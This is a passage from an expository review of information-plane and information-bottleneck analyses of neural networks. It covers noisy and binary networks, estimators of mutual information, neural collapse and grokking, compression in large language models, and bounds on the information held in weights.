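To find out what makes the information fall, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single noisy tanh unit, $T=\tanh(wX+b)+Z$, where the noise $Z$ had standard deviation $\sigma=0.01$. Its four possible inputs were −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight $w$ started at zero and grew during training, while the bias $b$ settled at about $-2.3w$, which put the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3, where the classes divide.

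With that bias and equally likely inputs, we can work out what happens as the weight grows:

| $w$ | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | $I(X;T)$, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | −0.79, −0.58, −0.25, 0.14 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 2 | 0.81 bits |

At first the four points move apart, and the information rises. Then the points for −3 and −1 reach the flat end of the curve. At $w=1$ they differ by only 0.003, much less than the noise, so an observer can no longer separate them. The point for 1 joins them later. In the experiment, the information dipped at around epoch 1,000 and again at around epoch 10,000, when these two mergers happened. The final 0.81 bits equal the entropy of the label, so the unit retains only the class.

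Without noise, the four activations would differ at every nonzero weight, and the information would jump to 2 bits and stay there. With much stronger noise, the three points of the larger class overlap at every weight, so the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. Whether the measured information falls therefore depends on the noise as well as the weights.

Points can also merge without saturation, where activations pile up at the flat ends of a function like tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues built a second example from two leaky ReLU units, which have no flat ends. The inputs were the numbers 1 to 8, with one label for the lower four and another for the upper four. The upper four points first moved apart and then merged, and the information fell as they merged, although the researchers had picked the starting weights to make the effect easy to see.

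### Clusters in the 2017 network

Goldfeld and colleagues then used the 2017 task and architecture with noise added to the hidden layers. With tanh and $\sigma=0.005$, the network classified 97% of the test patterns correctly, and the information in its layers rose and later fell. To the extent that the estimator is accurate, this was a fall in true mutual information, which the noise made possible.

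The fifth hidden layer has three units, so its activations can be plotted as points in a cube. Early in training the points spread out along a curve, and the information rose. Around epoch 80 they began to cluster, and the information fell. Later the saturating units pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube, and the information fell further.

If clustering causes compression, preventing the clusters should also prevent the compression. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this by training the same network again, this time nudging the rows of every weight matrix towards being orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1) after each update. This stops the weights from growing, so most units never saturate. No tight clusters formed, and apart from small fluctuations at the start, the information didn't fall. The network classified 98% of the test patterns correctly.

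A version with no nonlinear functions reached only 89% accuracy, but its layers still lost some information, because the points formed several clusters and the layers projected them into fewer dimensions. The ReLU version reached 96% and showed almost no compression. ReLU units gather points at zero but also let other points move off without limit in the positive direction, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

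As with the single neuron, the effect of clustering on mutual information depended on the amount of noise. In a tanh network with $\sigma=0.01$, the units saturated and the points clustered, but the mutual information fell only slightly because the noise had already blurred points of the same class together before the clusters tightened.

Neither $I(X;T)$ nor $H(\hat T)$ shows which inputs have merged, so Goldfeld and colleagues compared the distances between patterns of the same class with those between patterns of different classes. In the unregularised tanh network, clusters appeared from the third layer onwards and consisted mostly of patterns from one class.

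Finally, they calculated the binned entropy $H(\hat T)$ for the noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as $\sigma$. It differed from the mutual information in value, but the two rose and fell together. The researchers concluded that the earlier studies of deterministic networks had been tracking how the activations clustered. The evidence for this is strong. The true information in those networks was constant, so only the positions of the activations could have changed the binned values. In the noisy networks, the binned values also changed with the clustering.

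The evidence on generalisation is weaker. In the tanh network, the loss on test patterns began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were compressing. The loss didn't rise in the orthonormal network, which hardly compressed. Goldfeld and colleagues took this to suggest that compression may not cause good generalisation, though restricting the weights could have improved generalisation in other ways.

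### Clustering in a wider network

The binned entropy becomes uninformative when a layer has many units. Goldfeld and colleagues calculated it for a deterministic version of the MNIST network, with just two bins per unit, for negative and positive activations. The entropy stayed at about $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats, in every layer and at every epoch, which is the maximum for 10,000 images. A layer of 128 units has $2^{128}$ possible codes even with two bins per unit, so nearly every image had its own code.

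The images were still clustering. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned each unit in the third layer separately, the entropy of most units fell over the 128 epochs. The average decline was at least 0.002 nats per epoch for every bin width from 0.0001 to 0.1. The distances between images also changed. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already separated the images by digit, while the two convolutional layers had done little to separate them.

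For wide layers, it may be better to measure the clusters directly, using distances or single units. These measurements take little compute, but they do not give one amount of information for the whole layer.

### Is clustering the thing worth measuring?

Geiger reviewed the studies that used the information plane and found that the compression in them was often geometric. He thinks this gives the plane "a renewed justification", since a plot of clustering can be useful even if it doesn't show a loss of mutual information.

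This defence has some merit, because exact mutual information does not depend on the size of a difference. In the single-neuron example with $w=3$, the activations for −3 and 1 differ by only 0.0008, but without noise this difference counts as much as one between −1 and 1. A later layer would need a weight of more than 1,000 to turn it into a difference of 1, and a disturbance of 0.001 in the activation could erase it. We have good reason to ignore differences that small if we want to know which distinctions the rest of the network can easily use.

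But then we have to decide what counts as small. One layer may have small activations followed by large weights, while another has large activations followed by small weights. Bins of the same width would treat the two layers very differently, even if later layers received exactly the same signals from both. The precision should be based on a property of the network, such as the size of the disturbance that starts to change its answers.

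Goldfeld and colleagues similarly recommend ideally choosing the noise level that gives the best performance on new data, as with any other training setting. In practice they sometimes used more noise, because the estimator needs more samples when there is less noise. The precision of their measurement thus depended partly on how much computing power they had.

### Compressing before estimating

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tried to make the estimate practical for wide layers. They kept the noisy network, but estimated the information between compressed versions of the inputs and of the layers.

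They rely on the hypothesis that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but earlier estimates suggest that about 12 or 13 numbers can describe how the images vary, or between 3 and 10 for the main features alone. If we can recover an image exactly from its summary, the summary is an invertible transformation, so it preserves the mutual information, as described earlier.

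Their procedure for MNIST goes as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the images. This is a network that squeezes each image into a few numbers, here four, and then tries to rebuild the image from them.
2. Train the classifier with a small amount of random noise after every layer. The noise multiplies the activations, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.001.
3. At each epoch, collect the outputs of every layer and reduce them to four numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the outputs vary most.
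4. Estimate the mutual information between the four numbers for the image and the four for the layer, and between the four for the layer and the label.

In the last step, they use the weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, which estimates densities from the distances between neighbouring points. These distances are short where the density is high.

Four numbers cannot preserve everything, and Butakov and colleagues proved that compression with PCA can lose all the information about the label. In their example, the first of two features varies more than the second, but the label depends only on the second. If PCA keeps only one number, it keeps the first feature, because that minimizes reconstruction error. The summary then has no information about the label, however much the original had. But no information is lost if the discarded part is noise that is independent of everything else.

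Between these extremes, they give a bound for PCA applied to data with added Gaussian noise. Reducing $n$ dimensions to $n'$ loses at most

$$\frac{n-n'}{2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats, where $\lambda$ is the largest variance among the discarded directions. For a layer of 32 units reduced to four, with $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance, the bound permits a loss of 9.7 nats. The label of a digit holds at most 2.3, so the bound gives little assurance unless the discarded directions vary much less than the noise.

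Butakov and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of blobs and rectangles, generated so that the true mutual information was known. Without compression, the standard estimators failed. On 8 × 8 images of blobs, the weighted neighbour method had a mean squared error of 75 on the raw pixels and 1.71 after PCA. On 16 × 16 images, it couldn't produce an estimate from the raw pixels, but its error after PCA was 0.67. The weighted neighbour method was also the most accurate of those they compared on compressed images, and it did better than MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information from the uncompressed images. These conditions were favourable, though, because the blobs and rectangles were designed to vary in only two or four ways.

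Butakov and colleagues then measured a five-layer MNIST classifier over 300 epochs and found no clear, large-scale compression phase after fitting. Instead, the layers seemed to go through several shorter phases of fitting and compression, and the number of phases differed between layers. The first change from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the loss, but they say this connection needs more evidence.

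The encoders make these phases hard to interpret. Each summary has only four numbers, while describing the images takes 12 or 13, so each summary probably leaves something out. By the data processing inequality, the information between the two summaries can't exceed the information between the image and the layer, but it can fall while the information between the image and the layer stays constant. For example, if training moved a feature out of a layer's four most variable directions, the estimate would drop even though the layer had kept the feature.

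### What each number depends on

Each repair gives a finite number that changes during training, but only after somebody has made a choice that affects the result:

| Method | What one has to choose | What the choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Bin width | Very narrow bins always give $H(X)$, and very wide ones give 0 |
| Noise in every hidden layer | Noise level | With too little noise the value hardly depends on the weights, and with too much the merging of points within a class leaves no trace |
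| Noise, then encoders | Noise level, type of encoder, number of dimensions | The encoder can discard any amount of the information, even all of it |

A value such as 5 bits therefore means little unless the precision of the measurement is also given. For a noisy layer, it means roughly that an observer could tell 32 groups of inputs apart through noise of the given strength. Values from two layers or two networks are comparable only if the same precision makes sense for both.

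We can trust a trend more if it appears across a range of settings. The late fall in the last hidden layer of the 2017 network appeared at every bin width that Goldfeld and colleagues plotted, but the fall in the noisy tanh network became slight when $\sigma$ was 0.01 instead of 0.005. The MNIST plots of Butakov and colleagues all use four dimensions, so they can't show whether the repeated phases would still appear with ten.

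## Do networks compress their inputs as they learn, and does it explain generalisation?

The 2017 experiment led to the claims that a layer's measured information about the input falls during most of training, and that this fall makes the network perform better on new data. These claims need separate evidence. Researchers have since seen such falls in many networks, including large language models, but not in all, and whether a given network shows one can depend on the estimator. They have much less evidence that the fall causes good generalisation.

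### The objection from ReLU networks

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the information-plane measurements with other activation functions. As Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi recount in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), tanh networks compressed in all their layers and ReLU networks did not, but the ReLU networks generalised well. So a network can generalise without the kind of compression that binning detects. The difference is consistent with how binning works, since tanh units saturate as the weights grow, which puts their activations in fewer bins, while ReLU activations can keep spreading out.

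Saxe and colleagues also questioned the 2017 explanation that random diffusion of the weights causes compression. They still saw compression when they trained networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes batch noise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues nevertheless kept the diffusion explanation in a 2019 paper. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) object that the explanation lacks a rigorous analysis of how the information changes.

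Westphal and colleagues reran the comparison with five activation functions (tanh, ReLU and three smooth or leaky relatives of ReLU) and three estimators, looking only at the final layer:

| Estimator | How it works | Result for $I(X;T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Rounds the activations and counts | Compression with tanh only |
| Kernel density | Puts a smooth bump on every data point | No compression with any function |
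| Gaussian copula | Rescales each variable to a bell curve and treats them all as jointly Gaussian | Frequent compression |

The true information in these deterministic networks can't fall, so all three estimators are responding, in different ways, to how the activations are arranged. Saxe's contrast between tanh and ReLU is therefore a result about binned values, and it counts against the 2017 claims because they also used binned values.

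Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure. For each input feature, they calculate how much that feature alone reveals about a variable built from the network's output and the correct label, and how much all the other features together reveal about it. The average of these amounts is low when the answer depends on many features in combination. When estimated by binning, this average fell during training for all five activation functions. It also fell as ResNets (a standard type of image-recognition network) with 20 to 110 layers learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

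But with kernel density estimation, neither the new quantity nor the old one followed an interpretable path in the ResNets. The binned result is also doubtful. Westphal and colleagues reduced each photograph to 50 numbers and calculated the information from 5,000 photographs with 30 bins. If they binned 49 of those numbers jointly, nearly every photograph fell in its own cell, and the estimate mostly reflects how varied the network's outputs are. We can't yet say from these results whether ResNets compress.

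### Networks whose activations are zeros and ones

If activations are discrete, researchers don't have to choose a bin width or a noise level. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks with real-valued weights in which every unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs either 0 or 1. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so they treated the slope as 1 when a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, and as 0 elsewhere.

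A layer of ten such units has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible codes. As with binned layers, $I(X;T)$ is the entropy of the codes, here at most 10 bits. It changes whenever training makes two inputs share a code or stop sharing one. These changes are real losses or gains of information, and the next layer can't recover what is lost.

Estimating the information accurately still requires enough data. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for about ten binary units, and 800 patterns for about seven. With more units, the estimate levels off at the logarithm of the number of samples, as it did in Goldfeld and colleagues' wide MNIST layers. In a test with 1,000 samples of random bits, the estimates began to fall below the true value at seven or eight bits. An earlier study of binary networks used at most 60,000 samples for layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible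 codes.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, on the 2017 task, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). In many of them they used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, at ten different strengths. They measured compression as the fall in $I(X;T)$ from its highest value in training to its average over the last 50 epochs, as a fraction of the highest value. They found some compression on every dataset, and in a large majority of experiments $I(X;T)$ fell by at least 25%.

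In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended training with slightly more than 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10$) of information about the input. Its codes had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit, and the network classified 96.8% of the test images correctly. So networks can lose true information about their inputs as they learn.

In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, $I(X;T)$ was highest in the first epoch, so it had no initial rise like the one in the 2017 plots. They suggest that this is because small random weights produce random patterns of zeros and ones, which have high entropy, whereas in a tanh network they produce activations near zero, which occupy few bins. The rise in the 2017 plots may therefore partly reflect where the bins were. In a CIFAR-10 network, compression came early in training, and $I(X;T)$ fell faster than $I(T;Y)$ rose. A positive compression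 score doesn't establish a separate late phase, because the score is positive whenever the final value is below the maximum. In one clothing network, the information in the last hidden layer fell and then rose until it matched that of the previous layer, so the last layer was then only relabelling that layer's codes.

### Does less information go with higher accuracy?

Nothnagel and Geiger then compared the final $I(X;T)$ with accuracy on held-out data, across networks of the same design. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If compressed layers generalise better, it should be negative:

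| Task and network | Rank correlation, last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 2017 task | 0.55 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.38 |
| MNIST, network with a first layer of 1,024 units | −0.76 |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, standard convolutional network | −0.64 |

They report 17 correlations, leaving out two layers too wide for reliable counting. Ten are significantly positive, four are significantly negative, and three are not statistically significant. In these experiments, layers that kept more information about the input more often belonged to the more accurate networks.

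Some of the positive results arose simply because some networks had too narrow a middle layer. In two of the designs, the width of this layer varied from two to ten units. Two binary units allow only four codes, so later layers cannot tell ten digits apart. Such a narrow layer keeps both $I(X;T)$ and accuracy low.

Weight decay complicates the other comparisons because it changes information and accuracy at the same time. In the small clothing network, a little weight decay raised both, and too much lowered both. In the MNIST network with the wide first layer, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy. To explain this, the researchers propose that a representation can become smaller by losing either irrelevant details or details the task needs, though they think the full explanation is more complicated even in small networks.

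These networks had at most ten units in the measured layers, so the result may not carry over to large networks. But it rules out a general law that more compression means better generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues' regularised network, which generalised well and hardly compressed, is further evidence against such a law.

### Shrinking classes and delayed generalisation

Compression and generalisation could also occur together because both follow from a third change. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that this change is neural collapse, in which a network's representations of training examples from the same class become nearly identical late in training.

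Their central quantity is the within-class variance, the average squared distance between a representation and the mean of its class. They first divide all representations by the length of the longest one, so that shrinking them all by the same factor does not change the variance. They also distinguish the variance over all possible inputs from the variance over the training examples, because only the first matters for new data.

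Their first theorem concerns accuracy on new data. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, each class mean lies at a distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary between them, and each class has variance $v$. The share of errors is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+m^2/v}$$

With $m=0.5$, the limit is 50% if the variance is 0.25 and about 4% if the variance is 0.01. If a class mean lies on the boundary or on the wrong side of it, shrinking the variance doesn't improve the limit.

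The second theorem concerns information. Sakamoto and Sato add a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ relative to the longest representation, to keep the mutual information finite. The information that the layer keeps about the input beyond what it keeps about the label then satisfies

$$I(X;T)-I(T;Y)\;\le\;\frac{v}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, reducing the variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the upper limit on the information from 2 nats to 0.02. With $\sigma=0.005$, the limit after the same reduction is 2 nats. The limit therefore depends on the choice of noise, as the results did for Goldfeld and colleagues. The theorem also shows only that the limit falls, and the information itself could fall at some other time.

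A third theorem relates these variances over all inputs to the same variances over the training examples. The difference between them shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples per class, and also depends on the size of the weight matrices.

In the fourth theorem, the training loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and the within-class variance after a number proportional to $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the second number is about 100 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. Weight decay therefore keeps reducing the variance long after the network has fit its training data. This would explain grokking, where a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, then improves much later.

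The proof assumes smooth activation functions, layers that narrow in a certain way, particular starting weights, and squared error rather than cross-entropy. It gives times by which the loss and the variance will be small, but the variance could become small sooner, so the proof allows for a delay without showing that there must be one. It covers plain gradient descent on the whole training set, so the contraction it describes doesn't need batch noise. This is further evidence that diffusion isn't the only possible cause of compression. But the proof can't account for the original compression, because the 2017 networks had no weight decay.

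To test the timing, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times the usual size, which is known to produce grokking. After 100,000 steps it classified all the training images and 88% of the test images correctly. Early in training, the training images were already on the right sides of the boundaries, but the representations of unseen images were widely scattered. They then varied the weight decay, with five runs for each value, and found that the variance on the training images fell when test accuracy rose rather than when training accuracy did. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier, as the fourth theorem predicts.

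They also estimated the extra information about the input with Butakov and colleagues' method, again using four numbers for each image and each representation. The estimate fell earlier when the weight decay was stronger. With the two strongest settings, it fell slightly later than the variance. The network uses ReLU, so ReLU doesn't always prevent measured compression. Some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the trend is more credible than the values.

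This is good evidence that tighter classes, less surplus information and better test accuracy tend to occur together under weight decay, but it isn't evidence that losing information improves accuracy. In the theory, the variance within classes limits surplus information and test accuracy separately, and in the experiments, weight decay could also help by keeping the weights small. Researchers also disagree about the order of events in grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that effective rank falls after generalisation begins, while *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy falls before it begins in all ten runs.

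### What counts as input and output in a language model

Until recently, most information-plane studies used small networks and fixed sets of classes. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied information-plane analysis to large language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, because its developers had published checkpoints (copies of each model saved at many points in training).

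At each position in a text, every layer of the model produces a vector that depends on all the tokens so far, so the natural choice for $X$ is the whole preceding text. Conklin and colleagues would use the whole text that follows for $Y$. Later positions draw on the earlier vectors, so errors in later predictions also affect how the model learns to compute those vectors.

But most long passages occur only once, so we can't see how the vectors vary for a given passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore replace $X$ with the last one, two, three or four tokens, and $Y$ with the same number of tokens that follow. With two tokens, the vector at "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat" has "cat sat" as its $X$ and "on the" as its $Y$. They treat the four-token results as less reliable because many four-token sequences are rare.

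### The soft-entropy estimator, step by step

Binning every unit is impractical at this scale, since the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers of 5,120 units. Conklin and colleagues use an estimator from Conklin's 2025 thesis that compares each vector with a fixed set of directions:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model, each up to 512 tokens long, and take the vector at every position in every layer.
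2. Scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
3. Draw 100 reference directions at random, evenly over all directions.
4. Calculate the cosine $c_i$ between the vector and each reference direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Turn the cosines into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{c_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\varepsilon}}$$

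5. Average the weights over all positions and calculate the entropy of the result.
6. Do the same for only those positions that have a given $X$, such as the token "cat". Average these conditional entropies over all values of $X$, in proportion to how often each occurs, and subtract the average from the entropy in step 5.

The result is the layer's estimated $I(X;T)$. Grouping the positions by the tokens that follow gives $I(T;Y)$ in the same way. Conklin and colleagues divide the values by $\log 100$ to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and average them over all layers, so the final numbers are for the whole model and can't be used to compare layers.

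For example, suppose there are two reference directions and two equally common tokens. One token's vectors always get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's get 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged over both tokens, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Given the token, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. The exact vector would carry 1 bit, because it identifies the token. Using the estimator is equivalent to showing an observer one reference direction, drawn at random according to the weights, instead of the vector.

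The number $\varepsilon$ sets how blurred this view is. Conklin and colleagues choose it based on the number of dimensions, so that they can compare models of different widths. For 5,120 dimensions it is about 0.005. Blurring avoids infinite values, but the blur comes from the measurement and not from the model, a weakness it shares with binning. The estimator also ignores the lengths of the vectors.

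The measurement is also coarse. At the end of training, none of the models compared scored above 0.15 for information about the current token. With 100 reference directions, a score of 0.15 is about 1 bit per layer on average, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can have an entropy of up to 15.6 bits. The models may well keep far more information about the current token than the estimator can detect, so a fall in the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost any.

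### Expansion and compression during pre-training

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimated information about the following token first rose. It then held steady while information about the current token fell slowly for most of the rest of training. This second phase started roughly when the model's loss on web text began to level off. With three or four tokens on each side, both quantities fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues found the same pattern with two other text collections, and with 50 reference directions.

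The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. Estimates for the 1-billion-parameter model rose in the first phase but then oscillated, moving slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues regard as optimal compression. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, did not approach it either. The researchers suggest that a model must reach a certain size to compress a given amount of data.

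The results for Pythia, a third family, complicate this suggestion. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still in the expansion phase late in training. Both had seen about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model was undertrained and that the smaller one had less data to compress. This is reasonable, but it uses the amount of data to explain results that don't fit an explanation based on model size. A proper test would vary model size and the amount of data separately.

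*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) supports the general picture with a different kind of measurement. It tracks how evenly the representations spread over the available directions, rather than mutual information, and finds an "entropy-seeking" phase followed by a "compression-seeking" one. Memorisation of short word sequences peaked late in the first phase, and answers to questions about long texts kept improving in the second. So we have fairly good evidence that the representations of many language models spread out and later become more concentrated.

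### How optimal is "optimal"?

Conklin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that language models approach the best possible compression of their training data. They measure this with the ratio

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(T;Y)}{I(X;T)}$$

which reaches 1 when every bit kept about the preceding tokens is matched by a bit about the following ones. They could not compute the true information curve for realistic vocabularies, so they assume that it is a straight line on which the two quantities are equal. As they acknowledge, this line generally lies above the true curve.

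The difference can be large. In the earlier example of four inputs with noisy labels, the encoder that kept 1 bit about the input has a ratio of only 0.53, and no encoder for that task can reach 1. The next word in a text is also uncertain, so a model could be perfectly compressed and still have a ratio well below 1. We therefore can't tell from the ratio how far any model is from its true limit.

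With short contexts, the line isn't a strict limit. The limit follows from the data processing inequality, which requires the vector to depend on $Y$ only through $X$. That holds if $X$ is the whole preceding text, but not if $X$ is just the last token, because the vector also depends on earlier tokens. For example, vectors that contained information about only the second-to-last token could still hold a lot of information about the next token and almost none about the last one.

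Rare sequences are a problem for longer contexts. If every sequence of three tokens occurred exactly once in the sample, each conditional entropy would come from a single vector, the same one whether we grouped the positions by the tokens before or the tokens after. The ratio would then be exactly 1 for any model, even an untrained one. Real samples contain many repeated sequences, but also many rare ones, which raise the ratio.

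Conklin and colleagues found ratios closer to 1 with longer contexts. They attribute this to the training objective and to the similarity between preceding and following text, but sparse data would also bring the ratios closer to 1. Sparse data is unlikely to explain the changes during training, because the text was the same for every checkpoint and the estimates for up to three tokens had begun to settle by 5,000 samples. So the two-phase path is better supported than the claim that it leads to an optimum.

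### What a correlation across 47 models can show

To connect compression with performance, Conklin and colleagues compared 47 models from six families whose weights are public. They used the average score on six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They also measured "preference information", or how well the representations distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. The rank correlations with the average score were:

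| Measured in the finished model | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the following token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Conklin and colleagues calculated the first three values from general web text rather than the benchmark questions, so the test answers could not have influenced them. But a correlation of 0.52 means the ratio accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the models' ranks. It also did not predict instruction-following scores, where the correlation was 0.07.

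Preference information did better, but it may measure something closer to what the benchmarks test. Raters often prefer answers because they are correct, so a model that separates preferred from rejected answers may just be good at recognising correct ones.

The 47 models are not independent, because models from one family share much of their training data, their design and often their tokeniser. If one family happens to have high ratios and high scores, all its members count as evidence for the correlation, and the reported significance levels overstate its certainty. The tokeniser also changes the measurement, because $X$ and $Y$ are different variables for two models that split the same text differently.

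Better models may also compress more because something else, such as more and cleaner data, raises both the ratio and their scores. Conklin and colleagues adjusted their correlations for the number of parameters, but not for the amount or quality of the data. The smallest OLMo2 model, which moved away from the line in its second phase, also performed about as well as the SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which Conklin and colleagues describe as competitive for its size.

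Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the clearest argument for a causal link. Conklin reasons that a system which can't store every detail has to represent things with similar roles in similar ways. A new prompt is then represented near familiar ones, and the model can respond to it much as it would to them. This is a plausible account of how compression could produce generalisation, on Conklin's condition that the discarded details don't matter for the task. That condition is needed because many of the binary networks lost information and did worse.

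But the correlations don't test this account. To test it, researchers would have to change how much a model compresses while keeping its data, size and training time the same, and then see whether it does better on new text.

### Changing the compression on purpose

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It uses matrix-based entropy, which is calculated from the similarities between representations and is high when they spread over many directions. During a language model's pre-training, the weight changes that would reduce prediction error repeatedly alternated between reducing this entropy and increasing it. The OLMo2 models instead showed a single long expansion and compression, but the two findings may be compatible, since short cycles could occur within a longer trend.

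The more useful result comes from a training algorithm designed to switch between reducing only the error and also compressing the representations. In GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, it halved the matrix-based entropy and reduced the prediction loss by 4.8%. On a multiplication task, performance on problems unlike those in training improved by 35%.

This is better causal evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers changed the training. It still doesn't isolate the effect of compression, since the algorithm also changes which objective the model trains on and when. Training a model with the same schedule of objectives, but without compressing its representations, would show how much of the improvement comes from the switching.

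## How much information do the weights take from the training data?

A trained network works the same after its training set is deleted, so whatever it retains of the training examples must be in its weights. Its activations show which details of a new input reach a given layer. To measure how much Shannon information the weights hold about the training data, we would have to train on many datasets and compare the results. With only one dataset and one trained network, researchers instead choose a code for the weights and count the bits, so the answer depends partly on the code.

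### Why one trained network is not enough

The Shannon quantity is the mutual information between the weights and the dataset:

$$I(W;D)=\mathbb{E}_D\,D_{KL}\big(p(w|D)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Here $p(w|D)$ is the distribution of final weights after training on the dataset $D$ with random starting weights and random batches. Averaging this distribution over all the datasets we might have drawn gives $p(w)$.

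Suppose a dataset consists of two labels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and training sets a single weight to the number of ones. The four possible datasets give weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The weight has an entropy of 1.5 bits, all of which is information about the dataset. The dataset has an entropy of 2 bits, and the missing half bit is the order of the labels when they differ. We had to know what training would do on all four datasets to calculate this, because one dataset and its weight don't show how unusual that weight is.

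Measuring $I(W;D)$ for a real network would require many datasets from the same source, a training run on each, and an estimate of a distribution over millions of weights. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) calls such quantities "notoriously hard to estimate" and notes that they give infinite or trivial bounds for deterministic algorithms. If we fix the random seed, each dataset leads to exactly one set of weights. If different datasets also lead to different weights, the weights identify the dataset, so $I(W;D)$ equals $H(D)$ whatever the network has learned. Deterministic networks cause the same problem for activations.

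Researchers still want this quantity because it limits overfitting. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) uses it to bound the gap between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ training examples, the average gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W;D)}{2n}}$$

with the information in nats. With 10,000 examples, 200 nats limit the gap to 0.1. With 20,000 nats the limit is 1, which tells us nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains the connection through stability: if the information is low, training gives similar results on different datasets, so the weights can't depend much on the peculiarities of one of them.

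High information doesn't mean that a network generalises badly, though. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) constructs a learning problem on which even related bounds that are tighter than this one fail, because the information they use reaches its maximum.

If we add noise during training, we can at least calculate an upper limit on $I(W;D)$. Suppose every weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at step $t$. According to *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018),

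$$I(W;D)\le\sum_t\frac{d}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\eta_t$ the step size and $L$ the greatest possible length of a gradient. In a network with a million weights, if the largest possible update is as long as a typical noise vector, the limit grows by half a million bits at every step. Since every step adds to the sum, the limit also can't show a network losing information that it had earlier. And ordinary SGD doesn't add this noise.

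### A code for one set of weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto proposed a measure that needs only one dataset. It comes from minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L_D(w)\big]+\beta\,D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $L_D(w)$ is the total loss on the training set. $P$ is a distribution over weights that we fix before seeing the data, and $Q$ is one that we choose afterwards, usually centred on the trained weights. The information in the weights is the KL divergence for the $Q$ that makes the whole expression smallest.

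We can think of this as sending the weights to someone who already knows $P$. A narrow $Q$ specifies the weights to many digits, which takes many bits. A wide $Q$ takes fewer bits, but it includes weights that give a higher loss. The number $\beta$ sets how many nats of loss we will accept to save one nat of description. When $\beta=1$ and the loss is in nats, the expression is the length of a complete code for the training labels, including the description of the weights, which the training loss leaves out.

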